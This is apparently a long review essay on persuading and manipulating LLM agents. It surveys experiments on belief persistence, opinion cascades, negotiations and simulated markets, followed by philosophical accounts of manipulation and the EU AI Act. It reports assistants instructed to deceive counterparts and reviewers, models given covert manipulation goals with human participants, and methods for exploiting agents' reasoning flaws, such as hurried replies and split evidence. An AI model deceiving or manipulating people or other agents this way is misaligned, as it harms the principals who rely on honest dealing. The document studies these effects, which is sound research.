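If an agent has changed its belief, its new answer should outlast the conversation about it. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested this with 56 pairs of opposing claims on controversial subjects, such as whether to research climate engineering. The agent chose a side, read an argument for the other side, and chose again. It then answered eight unrelated questions before choosing a final time. If the agent had switched sides after reading the argument, the change counted as persistent if it kept its new answer in the final choice and as faded if it went back to its first.

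The experiment used five persuasive tactics: logical argument, evidence, appeals to authority, urgency, and anchoring, which means making a demanding request first so that a milder one seems reasonable. It also included a control with no tactic.

| Model | Persisted, no tactic | Persisted, with a tactic | Faded, with a tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 52% | 63–69% | 21–24% |
| Mistral Nemo | 33% | 42–46% | 3–7% |
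| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 87% | 66–81% | 0–1% |

With GPT-4.1 nano, about a quarter of the changes of answer that followed a persuasive argument disappeared after eight unrelated questions. A test that stopped at the answer given right after the argument would have counted all of those changes as successful persuasion.

In the control condition, which used no persuasive tactic, Llama changed its stance and kept the new one in 87% of trials, and every tactic lowered that figure. Without the control, Llama would have looked like the most persuadable of the three models, when in fact its answers were unstable. For the other two models, the tactics raised an already high rate of change by 9 to 18 percentage points.

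Even the persistent changes fall short of a settled belief. The eight questions came in the same conversation, so the model could still read the original argument. A harder test would be to start a new conversation and carry over only the agent's own notes.

The quality of the reasons made little visible difference. GPT-4.1 nano kept its new stance in 63% of trials after a logical argument and 66% after an appeal to urgency. The three-point gap could easily be due to chance. The claims also had no correct answer, so the researchers could not say which changes were improvements. Still, a discerning listener should have responded much more to logic than to urgency, since urgency is no reason to think that a claim about the climate is true.

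#### Does the new view affect later work?

Jeong and colleagues then looked for effects on what the agent did next. After an argument about one of five controversial claims, the agent had to agree or disagree with the claim, restate the position in its own words and name a consideration it would apply in future. It then did an unrelated task, either writing a computer program or researching a topic on the web. For comparison, some agents had a neutral conversation of the same length before the task, and others had no conversation.

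These runs used GPT-4.1 nano, with five programming problems and five research topics. The averages below come from their results.

| What the agent did | No earlier conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent programming | 21 s | 51 s | 25 s |
| Size of each revision to the program | 8.3 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| Time spent on web research | 83 s | 61 s | 96 s |
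| Web searches | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Websites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Jeong and colleagues found an effect they call persuasion propagation. After a persuasive conversation, agents spent 56% more time on web research, visited 16% more websites and programmed much faster than after a neutral one. Ten of the twelve differences measured were statistically distinguishable from zero.

The first column makes it harder to tell what propagated. On most measures, the agents that had read a persuasive argument behaved much like agents that had talked to nobody. They visited 16% more websites than the neutral group but 2% fewer than the group with no conversation. The neutral conversation changed behaviour most, perhaps because of something in its content. Jeong and colleagues note the resemblance and point out that any added conversation can affect how an agent works.

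There is also little sign that a change of belief caused the differences in behaviour. The agents did more web research after a persuasive conversation whether or not they had changed their stance. In a separate comparison, agents that changed their stance ran more searches than agents that didn't (5.3 against 3.3), but agents weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Combinations of persona and tactic that produced more lasting changes of stance didn't reliably produce larger changes in behaviour.

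In a further experiment, the researchers skipped the persuasion and instead told the agent in its instructions, just before the task, that it believed or disbelieved a claim. Agents averaged 3.2 searches when told they believed the claim, 4.4 when told they disbelieved it, and 4.3 in a neutral group. Giving agents the belief directly therefore reduced searching, whereas the persuasive conversation was associated with more of it. If the belief itself caused the change in searching, both methods should have changed it in the same direction.

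The tasks were unrelated to the claims, so the experiment tests for side effects and provides little evidence about whether the agent uses its new belief where it should. A more direct test would be to persuade an agent that climate engineering is too risky, then later ask it to rank research proposals, including one on climate engineering, without mentioning the earlier argument.

#### Beliefs that spread through a group

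On a shared forum, an agent that has changed its mind can influence others. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) simulates this with five networks of 18 to 42 agents, whose links copy those between real Twitter users. In each run, either one agent has instructions to argue for a policy statement, or two agents argue opposite sides. The rest can post, comment, like and repost for ten rounds. The 4,400 runs cover 55 statements and four models from OpenAI and Google.

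After each round, every ordinary agent answered a multiple-choice question about its view, with seven options from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each option and took the average,

b = Σ pₖ × (k − 1)/6,

where pₖ is the probability of option k. An agent that is torn equally between options 5 and 6 gets b = 0.75. This detects shifts too small to change the option the agent would pick.

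With a single persuader, average opinion usually moved towards its side. In GPT-4o's runs, 53% of agents ended on that side after moving at least 0.10 in its direction. With two opposing persuaders, average opinion finished much closer to the view the same model gives when asked without any discussion. Many agents also wavered, including the 58% of GPT-4o agents that started near neutral and swung back and forth.

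The agents rarely mentioned these shifts. Only 0.18% of their messages stated a reversal of opinion, and 12.4% softened an earlier position. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 53%, because each agent writes many messages and a shift of 0.10 needn't reverse its view. But someone who monitored only the messages would have missed many of the shifts. A sycophantic agent can do the opposite, announcing agreement it doesn't keep.

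Agents that were not told to persuade anyone also passed influence on. When two persuaders competed, the researchers compared what each agent had just read with its next change of opinion. Over ten rounds, reading posts directly from the persuader who opposed the statement was associated with a total shift of 0.22 to 0.32 towards that side, depending on the model. Reading the same persuader's position as relayed by ordinary agents was associated with a further shift of 0.015 to 0.053. With only one persuader, neither kind of exposure was consistently related to the next change.

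These are associations, since nobody randomly assigned agents to read particular posts. The design may also make opinions look steadier than they are. An agent's starting opinion depended on its position in the network. After each round, the simulation rewrote the agent's self-description to match its latest measured opinion, so part of what persisted from round to round was in the agent's instructions.

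The experiment didn't vary the strength of the arguments. If agents fall back towards a default view when two sides disagree, they may have weighed both cases and found them equal, or they may have followed whoever was talking, so that the two influences cancelled. Giving one side clearly better arguments would help show which happened.

### Changed choices

In some experiments, researchers ask an agent what it would do and treat the answer as a choice. In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024), one model tries to change another's decision in a moral dilemma. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B changed their original decision in almost half of the ambiguous scenarios, while other models did so less often. In scenarios with a clear answer, persuasion hardly worked on any of them. This is mild evidence of discernment, since a sensible agent should be easier to persuade when both sides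 have some merit. But a decision in an imaginary dilemma doesn't commit the agent to any action, so it is closer to a statement than to a choice.

#### Scheduling a meeting

In Smith and colleagues' study of scheduling negotiations, two assistants have up to twelve turns to agree on a meeting time for their users. The outcome matters to both sides because each scores 1 for its preferred time, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for an inconvenient one or no meeting. In the baseline, the first assistant negotiates fairly. In the other runs, it is instructed to use persuasion, deception or coercion. The study covered 18 pairings of models, with 100 runs per pairing for each set of instructions.

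The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows the highest average score the first assistant could have had, assuming every other run ended in an acceptable slot.

| Instruction | Preferred slot | No meeting | Highest possible average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | not given | 0.51 |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

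Persuasion won the preferred slot thirteen times as often as fair negotiation, but it brought almost no gain on average because so many talks collapsed, leaving the user without a meeting. Usually, the counterpart, most often Claude Sonnet 4.6, had offered a compromise and the persuader had turned it down. Persuasion lowered the score in five of the six pairings with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the counterpart, but raised it in seven of the other twelve. Counting only preferred slots would therefore make persuasion look much more successful than it was.

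Deception raised the average score by 0.28 to 0.29, with a clear gain in 15 of the 18 pairings and a loss in none. Coercion had the same trouble as persuasion, though the eight-turn limit on its talks probably increased the number that failed.

A false reason can still be a good one to a listener who can't check it. If an assistant says that its user will be in hospital on Tuesday, agreeing to Wednesday is sensible. The weakness is in trusting an unverified claim from a party with something to gain. The persuasion runs don't show what good reasons can achieve, because the instruction to persuade also seems to have made the first assistant less willing to compromise, and some of the preferred slots may have gone to the side that held out longer. The results therefore don't establish that bad reasons moved these agents more than good ones.

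One could separate these effects by giving the first assistant a real and important reason for its preferred slot in half of the runs and a trivial one in the rest, while requiring it to accept any reasonable compromise. A discerning counterpart would then give way more often when the reason was real and important.

In three other settings, the counterpart was a reviewer with grounds to reject a request. Every model that Smith and colleagues tested turned some rejections into approvals, most often by deception.

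#### Choosing what to buy

Researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University built a simulated market in which assistants shop for customers and deal with agents that represent businesses. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) reports that leading models could make close to the best possible purchases, but only when the search for suitable businesses worked ideally. Results got much worse as the market grew.

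All the models showed a strong bias towards the first proposal they received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. Of the experiments on choices, this comes closest to the comparison between good and bad reasons, because a fast reply, unlike quality, is usually not what the customer wants. A person in a hurry might reasonably take the first adequate offer, but a program could wait a few seconds for the others with almost no loss to its principal.

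The bias also shows that a seller can change a buyer's choice without changing the buyer's beliefs. The buyer may still know that a later offer is better, and say so if asked. A seller would do better to answer such a buyer faster, since modeling the buyer's evaluative criteria would help little.

InfoQ's *AI Agents Fail Manipulation Tests in Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace Simulation* (2025) reports that buying agents failed tests of whether businesses could manipulate them. Such a failure is a clear sign that the buyer is gullible. A buyer that passed would still need a second test, in which a business with better goods argues for them honestly, to show that it doesn't ignore sellers altogether.

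### Telling strong arguments from weak ones

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) use questions with known answers and try to persuade models both towards the truth and away from it. A model does well only if it both accepts corrections and resists misleading arguments.

Many disputes have no agreed answer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied fifteen legal cases on which appeal judges in the United States, England and Wales, or Ireland had disagreed. Four language models wrote 1,200 arguments as advocates, half for each side. Twenty model configurations acted as judges, some of them the same model with more or less time to reason. Three of the advocate models were also among the judges. Each judge read the facts and one argument per side, written by different advocates, and decided who should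 win.

Each advocate argued for both sides of every case, with the pairings drawn at random. If the arguments made no difference, each would therefore win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure how far a judge departs from this. If two advocates meet *n* times and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the decisions, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 decisions, p₂ = |75 − 25| / 200 = 0.25. The score is 0 for a judge that the advocates never affect, and 0.5 for a judge that always sides with the same advocate.

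All the judges were persuadable to some degree, and who argued the case mattered a great deal, whatever its merits. Across all pairs of advocates, the better one won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the strongest won 63% to just over 90% of the time.

The judges preferred some arguments to others, but the advocates earned the label "stronger" by being more convincing, which could reflect better legal points or better style. To find out which, Suttle and Lillis had the advocates write half of their arguments after reading a summary of what the real lawyers had argued. If the stronger advocates won by spotting better points, the summary should have narrowed their lead, but for most judges the lead hardly changed. This suggests that a good part of their advantage comes from presentation, unless they also made better use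 of the summary.

When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the least persuadable judge was GPT-5 nano with its reasoning set to the minimum, a small model that probably doesn't have the firmest grasp of appeal law. A judge can get a low persuadability score by forming its own view of the case and sticking to it, or by failing to tell the arguments apart and deciding more or less at random. Suttle and Lillis found signs of the second in at least some models. One way to separate the two is to show a judge the same pair of arguments in the opposite order, since a judge with its own view should reach the same decision both times.

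## What manipulation is, and whether an artificial agent can suffer it

One agent can talk another out of a correct answer with a bad argument. Whether this is manipulation depends on what manipulation is and whether anyone can manipulate a program. Philosophers have argued about the first question for decades, nearly always with people in mind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a survey last revised in March 2026, opens with Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another. Giving her reasons hasn't worked. He could charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement or threaten to sulk. Most people would call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common. Exaggeration misleads Tonya, while nagging wears her down without misleading her.

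The survey separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. The distinction is useful when discussing programs, because it may be possible to manipulate a program without wronging it.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally influences someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. The influence is hidden if the target is unaware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision.

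One of their examples is a cafeteria that puts the healthy food at eye level. Customers choose more of it without noticing why, so this is plausibly manipulative, though it may still be justified. A nutrition label isn't manipulative, because customers can read it and think about it. Deception is a special case of hidden influence. For instance, someone who wants their partner to clean the house might falsely say that their mother is coming to visit.

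This definition separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are usually done openly. For example, a person who hands over a wallet at gunpoint knows why they are doing it.

But some manipulation seems to be open. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin. Adams and Wilson are competing for a promotion, and Wilson is a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, and he doesn't hide that he wants her to relapse. She relapses after a stressful event and loses the promotion.

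Susser and colleagues suspect that in apparent cases of open manipulation, the manipulator has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. Once people know about an influence, they can take it into account when they decide. Adams, however, wasn't trying to hide anything. Wilson knew what Adams was doing and relapsed anyway, so knowing about an influence doesn't guarantee that people can resist it.

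Klenk also objects that, if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices. If a salesperson appealed to a buyer's pride, whether this was manipulation would depend on how alert the buyer was. This objection is weaker, because Susser and colleagues can reply that the salesperson attempted to manipulate the buyer and failed. Similarly, a burglar who finds the door locked has only attempted a burglary, but is still to blame for trying.

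### Getting round the target's reason

According to *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014), the dominant view among philosophers, if there is one, is that a manipulator intentionally bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. The clearest example would be a subliminal message that made people buy a drink without thinking about it, although real subliminal messages probably don't work like that.

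It is hard to decide how much this view should cover. If the influence has to bypass deliberation altogether, then none of Irving's tactics is manipulation, because Tonya still deliberates. If any non-rational influence is enough, then dressing smartly for a job interview is manipulation, since one good suit is little evidence of what a person is like at work. Showing smokers frightening pictures of the effects of smoking would also be manipulation when the pictures tell them nothing new.

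*The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (McKenna, 2025) discusses a film that shows the horrors of factory farming with almost no commentary. On some definitions, the film-makers are not engaged in rational persuasion because they never state a reason. But a viewer who turns against factory farming because of what the film shows is responding to a good reason. McKenna concludes that the method of persuasion and the rationality of the resulting change of mind should be assessed separately.

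Gorin argues that a manipulator can also leave the target's reasoning intact. In a later definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Suppose a candidate gives voters sound arguments for cutting pollution. He doesn't care about pollution and uses these arguments only because polls show that they win votes. If the polls had favoured astrology, he would have talked about astrology. The voters reason well, but they reach a sensible conclusion only by luck, because he didn't choose the arguments for their quality.

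Even a persuader who cares about the truth can manipulate through good reasons. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna supports a right to abortion and offers accurate, relevant reasons. She also knows some true facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her view. She thinks that would be a mistake, and deliberately doesn't mention them.

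Breakey calls this rational manipulation, and gives five conditions for it:

1. The persuader is trying to convince the other person of a claim.
2. She sincerely believes that the claim is true and justified.
3. She knows of some accurate information that the other person might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves this information out, because she fears it would mislead him.
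5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to do this.

The fourth condition doesn't cover a persuader who is short of time and puts her best points first, though this excuse weakens as the conversation goes on. The fifth exempts people whose role is well known. Jurors know that the rules of evidence keep some facts from them, and customers know that salespeople make the case for buying. According to Breakey, Anna wrongs Bob partly because he hasn't agreed to this kind of discussion. He wants to base his decision on all the evidence he would consider relevant, and her strategy works only if he doesn't know about it.

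### The persuader's own standards

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that has little to do with the choice at hand. Noggle judges this by the persuader's own standards, so a person who sincerely passes on a mistake is not a manipulator.

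Shakespeare's Iago fits this account well. He makes Othello jealous while knowing that Othello has nothing to be jealous about.

Noggle's account has more trouble with an example by Anne Barnhill, which Klenk discusses. Mike doesn't want his daughter Janice to go to New York on holiday because he thinks it's dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike sincerely thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty. Her guilt is fitting by his own standards, so on Noggle's account he hasn't manipulated her, though many people would say he has. Other philosophers use objective standards instead. By those standards, Mike manipulates Janice if her guilt is excessive, but every honest mistake risks counting as manipulation unless the definition adds a condition about intention.

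Pressure causes a different problem, because a teenager who nags for a new phone need not give the parent any false belief or unsuitable emotion. In 2025 Noggle revised his theory to cover such cases. He now holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and that someone who gives in to pressure makes the mistake of acting against their own better judgement. This fits a parent who buys the phone while thinking it a bad idea. It is less convincing for a patient who takes a medicine because refusing would upset the doctor. The patient isn't convinced that the medicine is the best course, but may reasonably judge that taking it is worthwhile to keep a good relationship with the doctor.

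### Indifference to reasons

Under Klenk's own definition, a manipulator uses some method to get a person to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons they have for doing so. The test is whether the manipulator would have used the same method even if it had revealed no such reasons.

This covers Adams, and also Zaire, a marketing expert in one of Klenk's examples. As she approaches thirty, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She understands exactly how the targeting works, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. On Klenk's account, the advertisers act manipulatively even though she knows what they are doing, because they don't care whether their pictures show her a reason to have a child.

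The definition is very broad. Someone who dresses up for an interview probably counts as a manipulator, because they would do so whether or not the clothes revealed a reason to hire them. Parents who distract a small child to get her into the car often count too. Klenk accepts consequences like these because he doesn't treat "manipulation" as a term of criticism and suspects that manipulation is often permissible. He even allows that coercion may be a form of it. He originally called the manipulator's attitude carelessness, but now calls it indifference because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "carelessness" suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care.

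The table applies each account to some of these cases, and assumes that the candidate cheerfully admits what he is doing.

| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassing or subverting reason | Noggle's 1996 account | Klenk's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subliminal message that works | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the advertiser thinks the desire is unfounded | Yes |
| Mike's guilt trip | No | Only if the guilt distorts Janice's judgement | No | Yes |
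| Adams's open temptation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The candidate's sound arguments | No | No | No | Yes |

Some philosophers doubt that any definition will fit every case of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a recent book in which Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting psychological weaknesses, concealment and unwelcome effects on the target. An influence with more of these features is more clearly manipulation, but no single feature is essential. Cohen unites the cases with a metaphor, in which the manipulator operates a person as if they were a mechanism. An artificial agent really is a mechanism, so the metaphor helps little in deciding whether one can be manipulated.

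### Definitions for AI systems

Most work on AI and manipulation is about AI systems that manipulate people, and its main difficulty is intent. Suppose an algorithm tests different layouts and notifications on a website and keeps whichever make people stay longest. It may settle on some that we would call manipulative if a designer had chosen them deliberately, although neither the designer nor the algorithm intended to manipulate anyone.

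One could conclude that manipulation doesn't require intent, or that the algorithm isn't manipulating anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists compromises, such as holding the designer responsible for not taking enough care. Klenk's account fits this case quite well, since the algorithm selects only for time spent on the site.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found that definitions of manipulation depend on four factors:

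- Incentive: whether the system does better, by the measure used to train it, if it changes the person.
- Intent: whether the system behaves as if it were trying to bring that change about.
- Covertness: whether the person is unaware of the change or of how the system is producing it.
- Harm: whether the change leaves the person worse off.

Their own definition uses the first three. A system is manipulative if it acts as if it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change a human or another agent. The words "as if" let researchers study intent through behaviour without settling whether the system has a mind. The definition explicitly allows the target to be another agent, which is unusual in this literature. But because it requires covertness, it excludes an AI system that behaved as openly as Adams.

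El-Sayed and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, count any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour as persuasion, and manipulation as one form of it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) build on this work in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, defining manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy. It bypasses people's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion, by contrast, has transparent goals and works only if the evidence survives the target's scrutiny.

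They distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage manipulation does to someone's reasoning, and they hold that every attempt at manipulation causes it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is against the person's interests. On this view, a failed attempt to manipulate someone into buying a bad pension causes only process harm.

To measure the two, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and others read information cards. The researchers gave the model a covert goal in every conversation. In one condition they also told it to use particular manipulative techniques, and in another they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. They counted how often it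 used such techniques, and compared changes in belief and behaviour between the people who talked with it and those who read the cards.

More frequent use of manipulative techniques was not consistently associated with more success. One reason may be that the measure of success counts every change of mind, including those that good arguments produced. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this and call the measure persuasive efficacy. The definition is also stricter than the experiment. If rational persuasion requires transparent goals, then a model with a covert goal does not meet that standard even when everything it says is accurate.

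The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of independent experts, calls the boundary between manipulation and other persuasion contentious. Developers can test for particular techniques, such as inventing statistics or exploiting fear, without agreeing on where the boundary lies.

### Can a program be the target?

*Inter-Agent Influence* and the other experiments with LLM agents show that one program can change another's decisions. There is a serious argument that this is never manipulation. On this view, manipulation is an offence against autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own life. Susser and colleagues describe its victims as people who realise afterwards that someone else was deciding for them how to live. A program that shops for cameras has no life to govern. Its principal sets its goals, and it doesn't reflect on whether they are worth having.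 It therefore has no autonomy to violate, and a seller that exploits it is doing something more like bypassing a security mechanism than manipulating a person.

The argument gets some support from how philosophers describe what is wrong with manipulation. Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", using whichever ones work. Treating a person this way seems disrespectful because a person is more than a device, but a shopping program may be only a device. According to *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, most philosophers working on the topic think that a manipulator must show insufficient concern for the target as an agent. If the program isn't an agent in their sense, nobody owes it that concern.

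The weak step is from manipulation to lost autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, written partly in reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so the two need separate definitions and loss of autonomy needs separate evidence. Sarah Buss goes further, pointing out that manipulators typically rely on their targets to make their own choices. If manipulation doesn't have to reduce autonomy, a program's lack of autonomy doesn't by itself rule it out as a target.

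#### A functional reading

The definitions can also be read functionally, as describing what a system does without any claim about its inner life. The philosopher Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator exploits people's capacity to respond to reasons in order to make them respond badly. A program can have this capacity in a functional sense if it weighs considerations for and against an option and decides accordingly. It responds badly if the way it weighs them defeats the purpose of the decision. On this reading, someone manipulates the program by choosing an influence that works because of such a flaw in its weighing.

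Sierra and Debenham's updating rule has a weakness of this kind. It makes an agent discard any observation that would bring its beliefs closer to ignorance. Suppose a buyer is 70% sure that some software is "acceptable", but the software has a serious fault. A single demonstration of the whole fault, which the buyer would judge "shocking" with probability 0.8, would change its mind.

A seller that knows the rule can split the demonstration into several parts, each of which the buyer judges "shocking" with probability only 0.6. (The numbers are invented, and each part has a weight of 0.9.)

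| What the buyer sees | Belief in "shocking", with the rule | Belief in "shocking", without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One part | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Two parts | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| The whole fault at once | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The buyer discards every part, so the seller has shown it the entire fault, told no lies and left its opinion unchanged.

Whether the seller manipulated the buyer in this example depends on why it split the demonstration, not on whether the buyer is conscious. If the seller had split it to make the parts easier to follow, it would have caused the same error without manipulating anyone.

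LLM agents have no such explicit rule, but they do have weaknesses. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models behave as if they had cognitive biases when they make decisions, and work showing that training models to suit their users can encourage sycophancy at the expense of truth. The buying agents that favoured whichever business replied first had another weakness. They somewhat resemble people who act against their better judgement, since an agent might rate a later offer higher and still take the first. A business manipulates these agents if it hurries its replies to exploit this weakness, but not if it just has a fast server.

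Hidden influence is harder to apply to artificial agents. Susser and colleagues define it by what the target is consciously aware of, so if a program has no conscious awareness, every influence on it is hidden, even a good argument. A functional definition could depend on whether the program can detect the influence and allow for it. To test this, a researcher might warn an agent that sellers exploit fast replies and see whether it then waits for other offers. Asking the agent what influenced it would be a poor test, because LLM agents in simulated networks seldom mentioned their own changes of opinion.

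#### Where the functional reading stops

One objection is that this reading counts too many things as manipulation. If I hold a match under a thermostat in a cold room, the heating goes off. I have exploited a weakness in how the device decides, but I have manipulated it only in the sense that a pilot manipulates the controls of a plane. The thermostat has one input and nothing to weigh against it, whereas the seller's demonstrations affect the buyer through their content, which the buyer treats as evidence for or against the purchase. The difference is probably one of degree, and a very simple buying program might differ little from a thermostat.

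The same condition separates argument from injected instructions, such as a line hidden in a web page that tells the agent to buy something. Injected instructions work because the agent mistakes them for a command it should obey, and they give it no reasons to evaluate.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a weakness. A buyer that takes the first adequate offer is flawed if its principal wants the best camera, but works as intended if she wants any decent camera within a minute. A seller that replies quickly exploits the buyer in the first case and serves it in the second. Whether a program has a weakness therefore depends on what its principal uses it for, whereas with a person one could ask what they would want on reflection.

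### Who is wronged

Even among people, manipulating one person can make someone else suffer. The philosopher Joel Rudinow describes a man who wants to get into a psychiatric ward and pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him and asks the hospital to admit him. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit anyone the police bring in as suicidal, so she has to do something she thinks is wrong.

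If a seller tricks a company's human purchasing officer, it wrongs both the officer, whose judgement it has abused, and the company, which pays. If the buyer is instead an artificial agent without interests of its own, the company still has the same complaint, because the seller has turned the company's means of deciding against it.

This fits Sophie Gibert's view that wrongful manipulation is wrong because it infringes some other right. One obvious candidate is a principal's right not to lose money through fraud. The case is harder when she loses nothing. Suppose a seller exploits her agent's preference for quick replies, and the agent buys the camera she would have chosen herself. She has no financial complaint, but she asked for a choice made by her criteria, and the seller overrode them. People often feel wronged by manipulation that benefited them, and she might too.

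Manipulation can also occur without wronging anyone. Two research agents work for the same principal, and one keeps citing a withdrawn study. Because the first agent defers to anything that sounds official, the second presents the correction as a formal notice. On the functional reading, this is manipulation. The principal gets a more accurate report and would probably not object, though she might prefer agents that correct each other by pointing to the withdrawal.

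A principal can also be wronged without anyone manipulating her agent. If a shop secretly pays the company behind her shopping assistant to make it favour the shop's goods, nobody has to exploit the assistant's reasoning, because it weighs the offers as its makers designed it to.

*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* defines manipulated behaviour from the target's side, as behaviour that an injustice explains. The definition was written for people whom technology manipulates, but one could extend it to agents. An agent's purchase would then be manipulated behaviour if an injustice to its principal explained it. This would be another way to connect the two questions, because the wrong to the principal would be part of what it means to manipulate the agent. The two research agents would then no longer be an example of manipulation.

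All this assumes that the agent has no moral claims of its own. Musiał (2024), in *Can we design artificial persons without being manipulative?*, considers hypothetical artificial persons whose moral status is comparable to that of a typical human. He reports an argument that building them to be devoted servants would be unethical even if it left their autonomy intact and did them no net harm, because their designers would have a manipulative attitude towards them. If artificial persons ever exist, a seller that exploits one could wrong both it and its principal. Satisfying the functional reading doesn't show that current agents have that status, since the buyer with the peculiar updating rule satisfies it with four probabilities and some arithmetic.

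### What the EU's AI Act protects

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act bans some manipulation outright. Under Article 5(1)(a), nobody may sell, supply or use an AI system for a practice that has all of these features:

- The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or a group of persons, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
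- As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group of persons.

Intent matters less here than in most philosophical accounts, because distorting someone's behaviour is enough even if nobody meant to. Harm matters much more. Akbulut and colleagues point out that their own definition is wider because it includes failed attempts and harms that are less than significant.

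The Article protects persons, and an artificial agent is not a person, so manipulating an agent is not in itself a breach. If a seller's AI system manipulates someone's shopping agent, whether the ban applies seems to depend on how much the agent decides on its own.

Suppose the agent only makes recommendations. The seller's system exploits the agent, which recommends an unsuitable investment, and the customer puts her savings into it. She has made a decision she would not otherwise have made, based on information that the seller's system distorted. The manipulation reached her through her agent, but the ban's wording doesn't require the system to address her directly, so the ban could well apply.

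The case is much less clear if the agent can invest the money itself. The customer may lose just as much, but she decides nothing at the time of the purchase. The words "another person" widen the range of people whose harm counts, but the system must still have distorted some person's behaviour. A court might treat what the agent does on her behalf as her own behaviour, as the law often does with human representatives. It would then have to explain how the system had impaired her ability to make an informed decision, when her only decision was to delegate, perhaps months earlier.

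In ordinary shopping, the harm requirement will usually not be met, so the other questions will not arise. Paying €20 too much for a camera does not significantly harm anyone, even if a seller's system gets thousands of agents a day to overpay, unless a regulator could add the losses together as harm to a group. The customer would have to rely on other laws, such as those against fraud and unfair selling.

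The customer would also have to find out what had happened. Jenkins and colleagues note that a person supervising an agent may see only its final output, although the important events happened several steps earlier, and that another company may hold the records. A customer who receives a camera and a favorable summary of its merits has no reason to suspect that a seller, rather than her agent, chose it.

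## Whether persuasion without refutation is manipulation

The car buyer says that her grandmother could not climb into the LandMonster, and the seller replies that people have voted it the best car for children. Someone who thinks that the seller is manipulating her could argue as follows:

1. The seller picks its words for their predicted effect on the buyer, not for their bearing on her objection.
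2. It uses knowledge of her criteria that she may not know she has.
3. It changes those criteria when that helps it to sell.
4. Influence of this kind misuses her way of deciding.
5. So the seller is manipulating her.

The buyer may be a person or a program. If it is a program, misusing its decision process means exploiting a flaw in how it weighs reasons.

### Choosing words for their effect

Nearly everyone who argues chooses words for their effect. Micheli (2011), in *Arguing Without Trying to Persuade?*, finds the aim of persuading in most modern definitions of argumentation. Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca define argumentation by the aim of winning or strengthening an audience's agreement, and Frans van Eemeren by the aim of convincing a listener that a standpoint is acceptable. On either definition, a seller that took no interest in how the buyer would respond would barely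 be arguing.

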